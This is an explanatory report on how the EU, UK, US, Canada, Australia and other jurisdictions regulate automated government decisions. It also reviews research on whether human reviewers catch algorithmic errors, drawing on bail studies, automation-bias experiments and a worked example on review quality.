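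The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt, and it might not cover a program that stops everyone's payment after a missed appointment. Article 22 does cover such programs. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict a system like Lavender or an autonomous weapon. If an agency later uses a military system for civilian policing, the Act applies to that use.

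The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and adopted the change on 29 June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses in benefits, policing and courts, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation will probably be delayed too, because it depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Some claimants could therefore face unregulated AI for several more years, although Article 22 already protects them if nobody reviews their case.

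### Britain's permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three old exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it may not automate a significant decision if it relies on one of the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime.

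In return, the organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result. These four safeguards apply to all such decisions, including those authorised by law. The EU version leaves more to each legislature for decisions authorised by law. But the safeguards do not require the organisation to suspend a decision while someone reviews it.

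The new rule lets agencies automate refusals as well as approvals, and a person who has lost an income must find out about the safeguards and use them. Supporters of the change argue that the old rule discouraged useful automation and left organisations unsure what it allowed.

Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. A significant decision based even partly on health or similar data may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or if it serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. These conditions would cover many disability benefits and any approval of an assisted death. They may protect benefit claimants less than they appear to, because the government could argue that the law already authorises automation. Since 1998, British social security law has allowed a computer for which an official is responsible to make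 decisions on benefits.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The definition puts into statute what the European guidelines had said about token reviewers, but it does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether human involvement in certain types of decision counts as meaningful. They could use this power to set high standards or to approve a weak form of review. British courts are free to depart from *SCHUFA*, which the EU court decided after the UK left the EU.

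Separate provisions apply when the police, prisons and other criminal justice bodies make automated decisions with adverse effects. These contain similar safeguards, but a body can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the reconsideration and so be unable to correct a mistake in the file, which was also a fault of New York's procedure before *Goldberg*.

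### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a broader treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires governments to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision that significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must have enough information to contest it and an effective way to complain. The official commentary mentions human review before or after a decision as one possible safeguard, but the treaty does not require it in every case.

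States can choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies that do not act on their behalf. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international law.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. It becomes binding only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it, and a year after it opened it had still not entered into force. It therefore gives a person whose benefits have stopped much weaker protection than the GDPR or the European Convention on Human Rights, which courts already enforce.

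### Three decisions under these rules

| Decision | European Union | United Kingdom | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an assisted death | Article 22 applies, with its stricter conditions for health data. Most AI uses would probably be high-risk, in van Kolfschooten's view. National laws require doctors to take part. | England and Wales have no lawful procedure. If Parliament created one, the stricter conditions for health data would apply. | A patient can consent to automation, and one who is wrongly approved will not ask for human review. |
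| Ending a benefit | Article 22 bans solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, usually a national law. The AI Act's duties follow from December 2027 if the program counts as AI. | An agency may automate the decision if it provides the four safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if it uses health data. | Payments can stop before anyone reviews the case, unless another law requires them to continue. |
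| Refusing parole | Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies, and the AI Act classes reoffending scores as high-risk. France bars its judges from basing the decision on an automated personality assessment. | The criminal justice rules allow automation with safeguards, which the authorities can withhold for security reasons. | No fixed standard determines when a board that nearly always follows a score has stopped deciding for itself. |

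## What do the United States, Canada, Australia and other countries require?

The United States has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. No federal statute gives people a general right to have a human decide their case, so their protection depends on which body is deciding and what they stand to lose. The Constitution requires due process from every level of government, and judges use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure a case needs. Statutes on particular programmes add other duties. Medicaid law, for example, requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they refuse. Federal agencies must also follow White House policy on their use of AI, which a president can replace without Congress's approval.

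### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

For several years the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program that the software company SAS ran. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with that of pupils across Texas and attributed the difference to the teacher. Teachers could lose their jobs because of a low score.

SAS kept its code and formulas secret. When the teachers' union sued, its expert had limited access to them but could not reproduce the scores, and the district had never checked the scores itself. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would require rerunning the whole calculation, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score. A teacher with a wrong score therefore had no practical way to prove the mistake, and the district had a reason not to correct it.

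In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith allowed the union's due process claim to go to trial but did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district should give up the policy and SAS could keep its code secret. He dismissed a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution lets a public employer use even a crude measure if it is rationally connected to the employer's goal.

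The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the teachers had no way to verify them. The case therefore ended without a final judgment, and other judges need not follow Smith's reasoning. That reasoning is still a stronger response to secrecy than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court let judges consider a secret score as long as they had other reasons for the sentence.

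### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules for US federal agencies. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets conditions for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Some uses count as high-impact unless an official documents why they are not. These include deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, detecting benefit fraud, allocating care under public insurance, and assessing people for bail, sentencing or parole. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so the memorandum covers much of the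 decision support that Article 22 leaves out.

An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, and a colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system and train its operators. It must provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system.

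None of this requires a person to review a case before the decision takes effect, or requires payments to continue during an appeal. The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal version of Robodebt, and the EU AI Act probably wouldn't either. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and small pilot projects. It does not cover state agencies, although states run Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring it.

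An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the duties for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting the duty would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Publication is a useful check, because an agency that has lost many staff could easily describe human review as an impediment.

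M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Biden administration had issued. The older memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI* explains that agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them and let anyone who preferred human review opt out of AI-enabled decisions. The new memorandum dropped these two requirements but kept most of the other safeguards.

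### Did the agencies comply?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or switch the systems off. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance entries for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use and had withdrawn four others. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy moved some systems out of the high-impact category, so the required practices no longer applied to them. This may have been reasonable, as the two systems Energy moved were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant.

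The departments of Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update. They run Medicare, the federal prisons and immigration enforcement, where a mistake can deprive someone of treatment or freedom. Without an update, the public cannot check whether a department had safeguards, though it may have had them. Almost no agency had used a waiver.

The Agriculture Department, which pays for food stamps, missed the deadline. Its inspector general found that it had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. Of the department's 82 AI uses, 73 lacked the authorisation its own rules require.

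In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the same department, said that staff and contract cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted software agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. Rojas was talking about IT tools, not decisions on food stamps, but the shortage he described would also make it hard to review benefit refusals properly. M-25-21 does not say how many staff suitable oversight needs.

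Agencies can also avoid the duties by arguing that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decision. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted this test in August 2026. Human review does not by itself make a use low-impact, because the use is still high-impact if the official only ratifies what the AI produced. OPM considers the decision the official's own if they examine the applicant's records independently and decide on that basis.

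This is a good test because it depends on what the reviewer actually does. However, each agency applies it to its own work. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that OPM expects AI that supports the evaluation of applicants to fall outside the high-impact category in most cases. If an official receives AI summaries of 300 applications, only a log of the records she opened would show whether she had reviewed them.

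### California's rules on dismissal and medical care

California's legislature has been more specific about what the human must do. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on AI in employment, partly because it would have required notices from businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. Senator Jerry McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947. According to the California Senate, the Assembly passed it by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, and it went to the governor on 31 August 2026. It would apply from 1 July 2027.

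SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate one who works through an app. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version defines such a system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI. The process must produce simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. Another analysis mentions school districts and other governmental entities in the definition of an employer, so the bill appears to cover both public and private jobs.

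According to Allwork.Space, if an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer must investigate independently and look for other evidence, such as a manager's evaluations or personnel records. The earlier version also barred the employer from using the output against the worker if the reviewer found no such evidence. The worker has a right to know that the employer used AI and to request the data behind the decision. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the rules.

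Under a rule like this, the Houston district could not have dismissed a teacher solely because of an EVAAS score that nobody could reproduce. It would have needed separate evidence, such as observations of the teacher's lessons. Even so, a reviewer looking for evidence to support a low score may find some fault in almost any long personnel file. The protection would be stronger if reviewers assessed the worker before they saw the score.

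In California, a health insurer may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software the insurer uses must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

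The law lets a program approve treatment without a clinician, so it requires human review only for denials, where an error is likely to harm the patient. It specifies what information the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time for the review. It covers only state-regulated insurers and health plans, not federal programmes such as Medicare's WISeR trial.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts automated systems by how much harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) introduced in 2019, applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgement of federal officials in decisions about people. It covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to simple averaging like Robodebt's.

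Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. About 65 questions concern risk. They cover, among other things, what the program does, where its data come from, whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, and how long a decision's effects last. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the system's level.

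| Level | Expected effect of a decision | Share of maximum score | Who may make the final decision | Examples of other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and easily reversed | Up to 25% | The program | General explanation of common results |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The program | Notice that the decision is automated; outside expert review |
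| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | 51–75% | A human | Explanation with every refusal; staff training; approval by the head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | 76–100% | A human | Further expert review; recurring staff training; approval by the Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, people must also be able to intervene at set points before the final decision. At every level, the department must tell the person affected how to challenge the result.

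About 40 further questions concern safeguards, such as consulting outside experts, testing for bias and keeping records. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for these questions can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score, which can change who makes the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a department wants a program to stop an income supplement for poor pensioners when tax records suggest that their income has risen. The recipients depend on the money for rent and food, and back payments would not undo an eviction. The department's answers to the risk questions score 58 per cent of the maximum, which places the system at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. But if the department has earned enough points for safeguards, the score falls to 58 × 0.85, or 49.3 per cent. This moves the system to Level II, where the program may stop payments by itself.

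The safeguards that earn the deduction may well reduce errors, but they do not make a wrongful termination any easier to reverse for a pensioner who has lost her home. A better design would ignore the deduction when deciding on human involvement and use it only to relax the other duties.

The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring older systems into line with the changes. There is little evidence on whether departments comply. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. Many of those tools make no decisions about people and need no assessment, so the difference is not the number of breaches. But it took an outside researcher to show how much automation the published assessments left out. The government launched its own register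 of AI systems in late 2025, with more than 400 entries.

A person cannot rely on the directive alone to overturn a decision and must usually use ordinary administrative law. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected that the immigration department had used software called Chinook to process his case. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and that the test was whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. Under that test, judges can correct a bad result, but they have little reason to ask how closely the officer read the file.

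The directive does not govern assisted death. Provinces run most health care, and Canada's Criminal Code requires two doctors or nurse practitioners to confirm that a patient qualifies.

### Can a computer make a "decision" in Australia?

Canada's directive assumes that a program can make a decision, but an Australian court has held that a decision normally requires somebody to think. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had asked the tax office to waive the interest on his tax debt. He received a letter saying that the office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He borrowed money and paid, but the office then told him that he still owed interest. An official had entered some details into a computer, which produced the letter from a template, and had not checked it before it went out.

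Two of the three judges in the Federal Court held that the letter contained no decision to waive the interest. They said that a decision usually needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how governments decide, and that people should be able to rely on an official letter without first finding out what was in an official's mind.

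The majority's approach protects the state from commitments that no official meant to make. But it also makes automated refusals harder to challenge, because Australian courts often review "decisions". A person who receives such a refusal might learn that there was no decision to review, and would first have to make the agency decide properly.

Australia's Parliament has avoided this problem in many areas by statute. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. A recipient can then appeal against the result in the usual way, but the provision also lets the state act as if an official had considered the case when nobody did. Migration law has a similar provision.

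A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would extend this beyond simple calculations. It would let computers make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Under the bill, a program could therefore supply the mental element that the majority in *Pintarich* found missing. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that an automated decision under the scheme would be harder to review.

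### The law promised after Robodebt

The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. On 20 July 2026, the Australian government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on one. This was a policy decision, not a bill. *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), a Russian-language report, noted that the government had not settled which systems the framework would cover, whether it would bind contractors, what explanations people would receive, how appeals would work or who would enforce it.

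The problem has reappeared in aged care. Since November 2025, human assessors have recorded an older person's needs, but a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has classified how much support the person receives. Some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had declined received a lower classification, which the assessors could not override. By July the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints. The Senate passed a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not yet approved it. The tool has the same defect as the Arkansas home-care formula, and Australia introduced it after Robodebt had already cost the country billions of dollars.

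Australians often cannot find out whether a program decides their cases. The Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and ten did not mention automation, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, although it used a program to calculate fees. That statement could still be true, because a simple calculator is not AI. The Commissioner therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automated decision-making, however basic.

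### Brazil, China and South Africa

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 gives people a right to request review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect their interests. The law originally required a human to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. An organisation can therefore apparently use another automated system for the review. It must explain its criteria on request, except where they are trade secrets. If it withholds them for that reason, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

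China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers state bodies as well as companies. When an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means. On paper, this is stronger than Brazil's right to request review, because the person can refuse the automated decision itself, but they usually have to know about the decision first. China's law on administrative penalties separately bars authorities from using recordings from monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, as evidence until they have reviewed them.

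South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is closest to the European model. Section 71 prohibits decisions with legal consequences or a substantial effect if they are based solely on an automated profile of the person, for example of their health, reliability or creditworthiness. There are exceptions for certain contracts, and for decisions under a law or code of conduct that protects the person's interests. In a contract case, the protections must include a chance to make representations and enough information about the program's logic to do so. The section might not cover a program that checks a single fact without building a profile, such as whether a grant applicant received a bank deposit above the limit. The applicant would then have to rely on the constitutional right to fair administrative action, which applies however the state reaches its decision.

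## Does human review catch errors?

Most of the laws described so far depend on a person noticing when a program is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that depend on this with research on how people work with software. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and most of these concern American risk scores used in criminal justice and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the word precisely.

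Green's main criticism is that people are bad at the job these policies give them. Green concluded from most of the available studies that even when officials are free to disagree with a program, they follow much of its bad advice and reject much of its good advice. An agency can also get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. A right to human intervention after a decision helps only people who know about it and are able to wait.

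Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes flawed programs look safe and moves the blame from the people who chose them to the staff who operate them. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS scores but let judges read them as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the scores are pointless if they never change a sentence, and raise the problems that worried the court if they do.

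He would therefore make agencies justify a program before they adopt it. An agency would have to publish evidence that the program suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it, and the public would have to approve. This might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to explain the 2014 analysis in which averaging nearly always got the amount wrong. But approval in advance cannot correct a mistake in one person's file, so somebody still has to review individual cases well.

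### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to fail to act because the program gave no warning, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. Psychologists found both mistakes in simulated flight tasks in the 1990s, and a 2010 review of the research concluded that training and instructions to check the system did not eliminate the bias. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

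Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran a series of online experiments, published between 2019 and 2021, on how people use risk scores. In the earliest, participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted how likely each was to cause trouble if released before trial. According to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the score alone. So on average, departing from the score made their predictions worse. The score's effect on their predictions also differed between Black and white defendants.

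The 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, examined decisions as well as predictions. Participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. Even an accurate score can therefore change what reviewers care about. For example, a doctor who saw a program's score for mental capacity might give less attention to pressure from the patient's relatives, which the score did not measure.

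Other experiments have found little or no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it, then made decisions about the teachers' jobs. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The 605 people in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. The 904 people in the second were more likely to accept a poor rating if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or an expert.

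The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to such problems. Their results do not show that people check algorithms well, because participants could have overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally.

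Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period in which a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records.

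### How judges overrule a score

Bail decisions provide the best evidence from real courts, because judges make many of them and researchers can soon see whether a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in an American city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The study covers decisions from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

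Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges had similar defendants. The behavior of people whom lenient judges released is therefore evidence about the people whom stricter judges detained.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the 62 judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent, about six judges, beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

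Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, but only the successful group used the right information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced certain violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this did little to predict their behavior.

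Judges also respond to factors unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who misbehaved before trial changed little, so public scrutiny made judges follow the recommendations more often without noticeably improving their accuracy.

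Judges in Kentucky already received risk predictions when the state added a recommendation on bail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. An agency that wants its reviewers to think for themselves could therefore give them the facts, and perhaps the risk prediction, without recommending a decision.

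### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, a test of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The judge mainly chose between releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return and setting cash bail.

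In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial with a newer method and reported counts of the judge's responses.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
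| Cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the score made the judge require cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not, so the total number of cash bail decisions hardly changed. This is probably why Imai and colleagues had found little overall effect. Even with the score available, the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations.

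Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on the similarity of the two groups to test whether decisions became more accurate with the score. Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants, and that the same number in each would commit a crime if released on a promise. If 170 of the people released this way commit crimes in the group without the score, and 150 do in the group with it, the judge must have picked out 20 more of the dangerous defendants with the score's help. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many dangerous defendants there were in total.

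In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following the tool's recommendations in every case would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have caused no trouble. These are interim results, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, which recorded all the information the judges had. Such records let researchers examine what judges know that a score leaves out.

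In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges got worse results by overriding the algorithm, while in Dane County the judge did better than the tool. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies covered different places and decision-makers, and one covered only overrides while the other covered all decisions. The Dane County tool was also harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time and the judge imposed it 25 per cent of the time. Whether a reviewer improves on a program therefore depends on both the reviewer and the program, and results from one court are a poor guide to another.

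Bail studies also test an unusually difficult kind of review. A wrong bail score is usually a wrong forecast, which the judge cannot recognise with certainty at the time. Many errors in benefits and medical care are mistakes about existing facts. The Arkansas program, for example, treated an amputee as someone with no foot problems, a mistake that a nurse who met him could see at once. When wrong data distorted scores in Allegheny County, staff caught many of the errors. Reviewers may be much better at correcting a false record than at improving a forecast, provided that they can look beyond the record.

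### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much of the research that Green relied on predates current AI systems and used laypeople or students. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a program that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either program, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

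This result supports Green's criticism and is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers to notice when a system goes wrong. But it is unsurprising when people see one applicant at a time. If a program rejects a woman with a mediocre application, the rejection may look reasonable by itself. The discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares her with similar men, so the agency has to test for it across many cases.

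Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent reasons. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested such advice in a randomised trial with 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent in the group whose advice contained no planted errors. The doctors' training did not fully protect them from the errors, even though they were free to ignore the advice. The sample was small, however, and the written cases left out the patient, who might have contradicted the program.

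Earlier work suggests why reasons might mislead reviewers. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the program worked. A language model can supply a plausible explanation for every answer, right or wrong.

In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge in the Wisconsin cases, and it made worse decisions than the judge. Models have improved considerably since then, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

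Recent evidence is more reassuring about whether judges defer too much to risk scores than about whether they decide accurately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the literature that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which introducing risk tools was associated with small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States and concerns simple scores based on a few facts, so it would be rash to assume that judges would be as sceptical of a well-written draft judgment.

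*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting safety without saying what the person does. It draws on a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. But where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both. This fits the evidence from Allegheny County and suggests that an agency should assign reviewers to questions where they know something the program does not.

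### Two reviewers and 6,000 approvals

A made-up example shows how much the quality of review matters when an act is irreversible. A program approves 6,000 requests, 120 of them (2 per cent) wrongly. A careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors and misses 24. A deferential reviewer catches 20 per cent and misses 96, assuming for simplicity that this reviewer never halts a correct approval.

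| | Careful reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals stopped | 96 | 24 |
| Wrongful approvals carried out | 24 | 96 |
| Correct approvals halted | 176 | 0 |

In both cases the agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every approval, but four times as many wrongful approvals go ahead under the deferential reviewer. The careful reviewer also halts 3 per cent of the 5,880 correct approvals, so about 176 people wait for a second look they did not need. If the second look takes two days and the wait does little harm, stopping 96 irreversible mistakes easily justifies the delay.

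Careful review does less good if halting a correct decision causes serious harm. Suppose an urgent operation kills anyone who should not have had it, and delaying it kills some of the patients who need it. If 5 per cent of the 176 delayed patients die while they wait, the careful reviewer saves 96 lives, but about nine patients die from the delay. At 41 per cent, the careful reviewer does no better than the deferential one, who saves 24 lives and delays nobody. At 54 per cent, the delays kill about as many patients as the careful review saves.

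A delay would have to be very deadly to reach those limits, but they fall quickly if the program makes fewer mistakes. If only 0.2 per cent of approvals are wrong, there are 12 errors, and the careful reviewer stops about ten of them but also halts about 180 correct approvals. The review then does more harm than good if delay kills more than about 5 per cent of those who wait. The agency would have to make the second look faster or reduce unnecessary halts.

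With assisted death, it is hard to weigh the harm of a halt against the harm of a wrongful death. But some of the 176 patients would suffer badly while they waited, so a fixed limit of a few days for the second review is as much a safeguard as the review itself.

Another reviewer can catch some of the remaining errors, but how many depends on why the careful reviewer missed them. If a colleague checks the remaining approvals and also catches 80 per cent of errors, only about five of the 24 get through. But if both reviewers read the same file, and nothing in it shows that a son has been pressing his mother to die, both will miss it. To find out, the colleague would have to speak to the patient or obtain new evidence.

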